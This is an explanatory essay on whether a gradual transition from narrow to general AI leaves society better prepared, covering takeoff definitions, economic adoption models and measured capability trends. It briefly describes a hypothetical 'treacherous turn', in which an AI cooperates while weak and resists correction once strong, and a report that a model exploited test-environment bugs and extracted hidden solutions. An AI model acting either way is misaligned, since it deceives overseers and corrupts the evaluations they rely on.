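# Whether a gradual transition from narrow to general AI leaves society better prepared

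## What is a gradual path from narrow to general AI?

Narrow AI performs well in one domain or on one kind of task. General AI, or AGI, matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. In a gradual transition from narrow to general AI, capabilities and their effects on the world grow in steps that are small relative to society's ability to respond. Many people who build AI or make policy for it believe such a transition would leave society better prepared for general AI than a single jump would.

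OpenAI claimed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the idea in *Our principles* (2026), writing that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, "and that requires time".

Whether the claim is true affects many decisions, including what a company does with a finished model. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company attributed that choice to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive at a single moment. Anyone who expects such a moment can prepare only by practicing on today's weak systems, treating them with disproportionate caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it releases each one and tries to learn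 from its use, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

Legislators face a similar choice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic backed disclosure laws while nobody could say what form the risks would take, then called for mandatory testing once it judged that the risks had become clear. This approach works only if some dangers become visible while there is still time to legislate.

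The claim also bears on how fast anyone should build AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company says in *Built for broad benefit* that it wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

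### Narrow and general AI

AlphaFold is a standard example of narrow AI. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence very well, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. No system is universally accepted as an example of general AI. A clear case would be a single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a paralegal and a programmer, and then learn a fourth occupation about as well as a new employee does.

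*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Researchers have since defined it in many ways. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a scheme that grades how well a system performs separately from how broadly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the scheme treats autonomy as a third axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it still sorted every system into "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five degrees of generality instead, the highest covering every cognitive task that people perform.

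A gradual path from narrow to general AI is uneven because systems gain some abilities before others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores AI systems across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both models are now outdated, but their results show how uneven progress can be. They did well where knowledge counted and very badly at storing long-term memories. A system can be far ahead of people in one domain and far behind in another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI need only surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous. AI may therefore reach the level society has to be ready for before any system qualifies as AGI.

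### What "gradual" can mean

People who call the transition gradual may have any of four properties in mind: continuity, speed, visibility or diffusion.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if there is a sudden jump in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. Firearms improved continuously, from early guns that were worse than crossbows to the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. The pace picked up sharply in the Industrial Revolution, but without a discontinuity. The development of nuclear weapons was discontinuous because a fission chain reaction could not be produced at all until many separate breakthroughs had been made.

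AI progress can be continuous and still very fast. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats continuity as a measure of surprise and illustrates both slow and fast progress, each with and without jumps. Continuity and speed are easy to confuse. When OpenAI said it now saw AGI development as continuous, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that the word left the company's expected pace unclear.

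Whether progress counts as gradual also depends on whether it is measured against time or against computing power and research effort. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a longer AGI safety report, describes an assumption of no large jumps given steady increases in computing power and research effort. If AI systems start doing the research, effort may multiply within months. Progress that looks smooth per unit of effort could then leave very little time to notice a problem and react.

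The speed of a takeoff is the calendar time it spans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) established much of the vocabulary on this subject, measures it from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* notes. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

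Visibility is how much of AI progress people outside the laboratories can see. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave staff confidence in scaling up reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The public first got to use such a model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The laboratories cannot see everything either. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has complained about having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

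This kind of gap could matter most for the share of AI research done by AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call that share the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. The companies can measure it directly, but everyone else would have to infer it from indirect signals, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable.

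Diffusion, the spread of an available capability into use across firms, governments and households, can trail far behind the capability itself. Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* reported that OpenAI warned in November 2025 of a growing gap between what AI could do and how most people used it. Researchers expect the lag to persist. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so neither date deserves much weight, but wording alone would not explain a difference of 69 years.

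People often confuse these four quantities with a fifth, the time left before general AI arrives, which the field calls timelines. This doesn't describe the shape of the path. Progress could be smooth and public and still reach general AI in 2028, or it could stagnate for decades before a sudden jump in 2060. Estimates of the time left vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, while some leaders of AI laboratories expect general AI within one to four years.

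The phrase "slow takeoff" can be mistaken for a forecast that general AI is far away. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon points out that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI helps to build better AI from early on instead of only near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

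### How fast is a slow takeoff?

The best-known definition of slow takeoff, from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. The test reflects the idea that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano expected the weaker kind to produce perhaps 50 percent growth a year and thought the two would probably arrive years apart.

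Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even China, in its fastest decades, grew by roughly 10 percent a year, and it was catching up with countries that had already industrialised. According to CeSIA, Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

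AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched historical estimates of world output for growth that would count as fast in Christiano's sense, meaning that output doubled without first having doubled over an interval up to four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the records are sparse. It found none since then, including the Industrial Revolution. "Slow" therefore means that growth keeps to the pattern of acceleration it has followed for about five thousand years, though the growth itself could be faster than anything on record.

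A takeoff can pass this test and still give little warning in economic statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. The table applies these assumptions over six years, with human output fixed at 100 for simplicity.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
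| 1 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Between year 1 and year 5 the total almost doubles, and ordinary growth in human output, which the table omits, would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes later, in year 6, so this is a slow takeoff. Yet in year 2, four years before the economy is doubling annually, a government economist would have seen two extra percentage points of growth, which could pass for a good year. A comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* similarly argues that if output doubled in 15 years and then in 7, an observer might recognise a new mode of growth only at the end of the second doubling.

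Christiano's test also depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. World output cannot double until firms use AI on a huge scale, so a company could have extremely capable systems for some time while output barely changed.

### The same curve with and without warning

Suppose one company leads the field, and we score its best system each year on an imaginary scale where 100 means general AI. The system scores 40 in 2027, 55 in 2028, 70 in 2029, 85 in 2030 and 100 in 2031. Suppose also that a system that scores 70 can do most of a junior office worker's job, and that parliaments, employers and unions begin to act in earnest when they see a system do that.

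If the company sells each system within weeks of finishing it, outsiders see the score rise by 15 points a year. They start to act in 2029, two years before general AI arrives. If the company instead sells the 2027 system but keeps every successor in-house, using them to write its software and run its experiments, outsiders see a score of 40 for four years. When the company announces the finished product in 2031, they see the score jump to 100 without warning, even though it rose steadily inside the company.

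Capability rises along the same curve in both cases and reaches 100 on the same date. The cases differ in visibility and therefore in diffusion, since nobody can adopt a system that nobody sells. Even in the secret case, a regulator with the right to inspect the company would have two years of warning, while the public would have none. Real secrecy is less complete than this, because staff change jobs and large orders for chips are hard to hide. Two years of warning would give people time to act, but they may spend it arguing about whether the score means anything.

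A society is caught unprepared for a level of AI capability if that level arrives before the society can prevent the serious harms it makes possible, absorb the ones it fails to prevent, and adapt its institutions to the rest. When a level arrives depends on the harm. If the danger is a system that escapes its developer's control, the level arrives when the system first runs inside a laboratory, but if the danger is mass fraud, it arrives when fraudsters can get hold of the system. Being unprepared is different from being surprised, since a town may watch a river rise for a week and fill no sandbags, or be surprised by a flood and stay dry because it has good levees. A society can also be prepared for some harms and not others. For example, a country might cope well with AI-written scam emails but have no defence against an AI-designed pathogen.

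## Why would a gradual path leave society better prepared?

A slower transition gives people more time, but they still have to use it to study new systems, write laws, retrain workers and build defences. The case for a gradual path therefore consists of several claims about what people would do with the extra years. These claims depend on different premises, so some could be true even if others are false.

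### What people could do with more time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave an early version of the case in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. They favoured a takeoff of years or decades over one of days, weeks or months. Other writers had mostly asked which speed was more likely rather than which was more desirable.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that early safety research is nearsighted, because researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take and may spend years on a problem that never arises. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a much better idea of the threat for part of the transition, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could make the research done then several times more valuable. This helps only if the systems that researchers can study resemble the more dangerous ones that follow, and whether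 lessons transfer between them is a hard question.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on the number of people who would join in. They expected that once general AI looked imminent, public support for safety work would match or exceed support for work on climate change, and total effort would grow perhaps hundreds of times. If each hour of work were worth three times as much and people put in 200 times as many hours, the work would be worth 600 times as much, before allowing for diminishing returns. This calculation holds only if the public recognises the danger and many people can work on it at once. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a research programme goes little faster with a thousand staff than with ten. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that sequential work has advantages but expected the quantity of work to outweigh them, and a slow takeoff also leaves more time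 for sequential work.

A gradual path could also make early failures survivable. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to learn by deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to minimise situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". When a weak system fails, it does limited damage, and its developers can correct the fault before they build a stronger system. But some faults might not appear while systems are still weak. AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is too weak to resist correction and stops once it is strong enough. Such a system would produce no small failures to learn from, however slowly its abilities grew.

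Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would offer some protection against a treacherous turn, because rivals would have time to catch up with the leading developer. If there were several comparable systems, one system's treachery would matter less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many powerful systems would be good overall, but expected it to keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while, which would leave more time for safety work.

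Political institutions could also use the extra time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that during a takeoff lasting decades, governments could try different approaches and keep what worked. Universities could train new kinds of expert, people who were losing out could organise campaigns, and states that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. If the takeoff lasted months or years, governments would have to rely mainly on existing institutions, and if it lasted minutes or days, only preparations made beforehand would help. Bostrom considered the slow case improbable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar concern that rapid change would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Extra time helps only if somebody begins the response early, and people do not always heed warnings.

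Finally, each generation of AI could help build defences against the next. In 2023, OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the output of more complex models, and later to help devise new alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems act as people intend). By 2025, AI-written critiques had helped people notice flaws in a model's work, and OpenAI had used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's own alignment. The company acknowledged that nobody had yet proved that the approach would extend to superintelligence.

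This last mechanism depends on both the number of AI generations and the number of years. Ten generations in a single year would provide ten successive assistants, but hospitals and power companies would have little time to install the defences the assistants designed. The assistants must also be trustworthy enough to use, and defenders must start using them before attackers do.

Several of these benefits begin only once fairly capable systems exist, so a long wait followed by a sudden jump would provide few of them. This is one reason someone can want general AI early and still want a slow takeoff, as Altman does.

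Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that anyone who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one. Safety researchers, however, should mostly prepare for a fast one, because few others would then have time to help and each extra hour of work would make more difference. The two recommendations are consistent because the first aims to make a fast takeoff less likely and the second prepares for one. They also warned against planning everything around a fast takeoff, since strategic decisions can change how likely it is. They suggested that AI modelled on the brain might be preferable in some respects. Its inner workings would be harder to understand, but that might also slow its self-improvement.

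### How many times can a government respond?

Suppose a government needs three years to deal with a new problem caused by AI. It spends a year establishing that the problem is real, a year passing a law, and a year hiring and training people to enforce it.

Suppose a problem appears at the start of the transition to general AI, and each law responding to it takes three years to come into effect. If the transition takes two years, general AI arrives a year before the first law takes effect. If the transition takes ten years, the government has time for three laws, which take effect at the end of years three, six and nine, and the second corrects the mistakes of the first.

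A longer transition allows more government responses only when the added time is enough to complete another one. If each response takes three years, extending the transition from two years to three allows one complete response, but extending it to two and a half allows none. Late detection reduces the time available. If nobody notices the problem until four years into a ten-year transition, six years remain, enough for two responses. Faster government has the same effect as slower technology. If the government could respond in one year instead of three, it could complete two responses even in a two-year transition.

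Repeated responses matter because first attempts at regulation are often poor. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on governing transformative AI, describes how governments that act early know little and may lock in badly designed rules, while those that wait may lose the chance to act. This dilemma is less severe for a government that has time to revise a flawed first law than for one that has time for only a single attempt.

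The three-year figure is only an illustration, and other responses take very different amounts of time. A software company can fix a security flaw in days, while a school system may need a decade to change what it teaches and retrain its teachers. A five-year transition could therefore be gradual for the software company but abrupt for the schools.

### OpenAI's version and the dispute over GPT-2

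In a 2023 statement, OpenAI supported a gradual transition mainly on the grounds that failures would be survivable and institutions would have time to adapt. It said a gradual transition lets people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy, introduce regulation, and work out collectively what they want while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI also argued that planning without such experience is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

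In the same document, OpenAI conceded that AI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if the beginning was slow. This weakens the case, because society would then have the least time to adjust when the stakes were high. To address this, OpenAI said developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

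In March 2025 the company extended the argument to iterative deployment, writing that if progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It said reactions to the launch of ChatGPT depended on how people expected AI to progress. Those who expected a sudden jump to AGI saw the launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but they would limit public use, so society would learn least from deploying the most dangerous models.

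OpenAI claimed that its caution over GPT-2 came from a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported the reply of Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, that none of the caution had depended on that belief. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled that the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked it for doing so.

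Brundage worried more about the standard of proof than about the history. The post gave the impression that concerns about a model are alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that until then a company should keep releasing products. Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage has the better argument on the narrow question. A developer that publishes a model in stages and watches for misuse makes the steps of the transition smaller. It can think this worthwhile without expecting a sudden jump. Someone who believes progress is continuous can still think that a particular release is too large a step or comes too soon.

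Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in Nolan's article that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be that similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, added that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

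### Waiting to find out whether a technology is dangerous

Economists have tried to make parts of this argument precise. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that speeds up output growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If it does, it damages every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

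The table lists the quantities in the model, with the values from their numerical example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N, O | A sector's output with the new or the old technology | Equal at the start |
| gₙ | Yearly growth of N | 2.6% or 3.8% |
| gₒ | Yearly growth of O | 2% |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% a year |
| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has struck yet | 20% at the start |
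| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster strikes, if one is coming | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |

A planner who cares about total output minus damage should switch a sector to the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is what the sector gains by switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is all the future output the old technology would have produced, plus all the future damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

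As time passes, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, which raises the left side. Each year without a disaster also makes it less likely that one will ever happen, which lowers μ. The planner therefore switches the least dangerous sectors first and the most dangerous last. If no disaster occurs, solving the condition with the values above gives the following path.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming (μ) | Sectors switched if gₙ is 2.6% | Sectors switched if gₙ is 3.8% |
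|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly confident that the technology is safe. Adoption takes a little over 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at year 20 but well behind by year 30.

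In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a technology's power can justify slower adoption. They assume that damage rises in proportion to that power, since an AI that writes more persuasively also produces more persuasive disinformation. If a sector cannot stop using a fast-growing technology, the damage therefore grows quickly too. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

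Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that was ruinous for a democracy, and so adopt early in a sector that should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. A cruder rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period would also be better than doing nothing.

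The case for delay rests largely on irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right side of the condition. The planner would then switch each sector as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one, and abandon it if a disaster struck. The other crucial assumption is that people learn about the danger merely by waiting, because whether and when the disaster arrives doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

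The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be applied to general AI, because the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, here 4 percent a year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense involves growth of about 19 percent a year. The model also covers only diffusion, since it assumes the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. It therefore supports slow adoption of whatever the laboratories produce, but doesn't address whether the laboratories should slow down.

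### When people learn only by using the technology

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, showed that the best rate of AI adoption depends heavily on what we assume about how people learn of its harms. In the model in his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people discover a harm only if they adopt AI, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely. The summary in Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Researchers can check a chatbot for wrong answers in a laboratory, but they can hardly use one to find out how a generation of pupils will change their study habits.

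Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 3. Suppose also that second-period benefits and damage count for 90 percent as much as those in the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below one third.

Now suppose the probability of harm is 35 percent and the planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully at once, even though the expected result in the first period is a small loss, 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. Full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so in the second period the planner can abandon it if it is and keep the benefit if it isn't. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585, far more than the initial loss.

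If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should adopt partially, at about 46 percent of the maximum, to learn something without committing everything. A more optimistic planner, who puts the probability of harm at 30 percent, would adopt fully if no learning were possible. With learning, this planner should hold back to about 59 percent. (These figures come from maximising the expected payoffs in the 2024 draft. Some of the draft's printed formulas for the thresholds do not follow from those payoffs.)

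Gans compares learning by doing with what he calls "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how the ability to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody can learn.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

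Both ways of learning give optimists a reason to slow down when adoption is irreversible. The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is sharpest when people can undo adoption and must use AI to learn about it. In that case, society learns nothing by waiting, so even a long delay would leave it no better prepared.

Gans had in mind harms from which a society can recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument works because the planner is still there in the second period to use the lesson. It does not apply to a failure that ends human control or kills most people, because nobody could learn anything useful from it. Developers have to learn about this kind of danger from weaker systems or from tests in secure conditions.

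In practice, people learn both by using a technology and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back later. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator can use taxes, bans or any other rule that depends on how far the firm has scaled up and when.

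They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best guaranteed result against the least favourable combination of what the firm knows and what it wants. This rule caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later, so the regulator doesn't need to bind itself in advance. The result holds when waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example by passing laws or doing safety research, even if larger systems are harder to make safe.

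Koh and Sanguanmoo's model covers the development of a technology as well as its deployment, so unlike Acemoglu and Lensman's, it can apply to the laboratories themselves. But the proof does not establish how high the cap should be, which depends on what the regulator believes about the danger. The model also includes only one firm, which cannot escape the rule, so the result does not cover a country that caps its own firms while a rival country continues at full speed.

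### Workers who need time to move

A gradual path could also give people whose jobs AI takes over more time to adjust. They need years to find or train for other work, even if society understands the technology perfectly well.

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model an economy in which machines become able to do certain jobs more cheaply than people. Wages fall in those jobs and rise elsewhere. Displaced workers move to other jobs at a limited rate, and in the long run everyone is better off. Lehr and Restrepo ask whether the government should tax the machines to slow the change in the meantime.

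They fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and production work, from the mid-1980s onwards. By 2007, wages had grown 16 percent less for workers who held such jobs in 1985 than for similar workers in other jobs. The model matches this gap if only about 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to move, though the workforce overall changes faster because workers retire and new ones enter.

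On these estimates, automation cost the affected workers the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime consumption. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, which the government then phased out. It would have turned the affected workers' loss into a gain of up to 1 percent. In versions of the model where workers can save, the best policy holds automation back almost entirely for the first four or five years. This delay has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance, so that people can save and start to move before their wages fall.

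Lehr and Restrepo also estimated that if the technology itself had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax on automation. Slower adoption and slower invention both help displaced workers by keeping their old wages up for longer. But slowing adoption with a small tax reduces output very little and raises money that the government can share out, while slower invention makes production more expensive for everyone and raises no money. If job losses are the only concern, the best combination is rapid invention and slower adoption at the start.

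The case for the tax depends on the government being unable to tell who has lost out because of automation. If it could pay those workers directly, it would have no reason to tax the machines. In practice, this is difficult. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but for every dollar of income that workers lost to trade, its payments rose by less than one cent. The model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so it provides no argument against slowing AI development for those reasons.

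Other economists have found reasons to slow automation that do not depend on fairness. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) conclude that firms automate faster than is efficient, because firms and displaced workers value the effects of automation differently over time. Slower automation raises total consumption early in the transition, when displaced workers need it most.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which retraining programmes can take only a limited number of people at once. AI eventually automates the same share of jobs however fast firms adopt it, but if they adopt it twice as fast, the peak number of people who lose their jobs at once doubles. Retraining programmes cannot take them all, and some of those left waiting give up on work permanently. A country that automates quickly can therefore end up with a smaller workforce than one that automates the same jobs slowly.

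In the model, the best speed of AI adoption is lower than the one firms choose, because no firm considers how its layoffs lengthen the retraining queue for other firms' former workers. The best speed is higher in a country that can retrain more people each year, because it can adopt AI faster without leaving people permanently out of work. Levy Yeyati therefore recommends expanding retraining first and then letting adoption speed up.

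## Has AI progress been gradual so far?

Measured AI capability has mostly risen in small steps since 2022, though the pace roughly doubled in late 2024. The public sees larger, less regular steps because companies hold back their strongest models. Workplace use lags well behind what the models can do.

### The measured trend

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the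 tasks are, not how long the AI runs. The human times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an experienced employee would.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, which places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, whose units are arbitrary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

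| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 174 |

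*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled about every six months, close to the seven months that METR (2026) found in its original data for 2019 to 2025. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the doubling time was just under three and a half months. This second figure is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere between two and five months.

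The newest measurements are less reliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the test can barely distinguish between the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, also exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimates its time horizon at either 11 hours or over 270, depending on how the cheating is counted, and trusts neither number.

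Epoch's index shows steadier progress. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The switch to reasoning models in September 2024 brought a small discontinuity, far smaller than the one created by the first nuclear weapon. The first reasoning model to set a record, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored almost 7 points higher than the previous best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was twelve weeks older. That was about thirteen months of progress at the earlier pace in three months.

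Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures had clearly sped up. Two straight lines, one for each kind of model, fitted those three best, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The three measures also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems with only five attempts each and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

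The latest record may mark a second change of pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A rise of fourteen points a year from Fable 5's score in June would have given about 168. One model is weak evidence, though. Epoch has also changed the statistical method behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so the newest score may not be strictly comparable with the older ones.

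### Broad and weak came first

The phrase "from narrow to general" suggests that powerful specialised systems come first and general AI grows out of them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described this path most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected companies to build many separate AI services, such as one that translates documents and another that designs circuits, each with a bounded job and no goals beyond it. The collection as a whole would have general ability, because some services would develop new ones on request. AI would still speed up AI research by automating it one task at a time, but no single system would need to rewrite itself. A society on that path could learn to inspect and regulate one service at a time.

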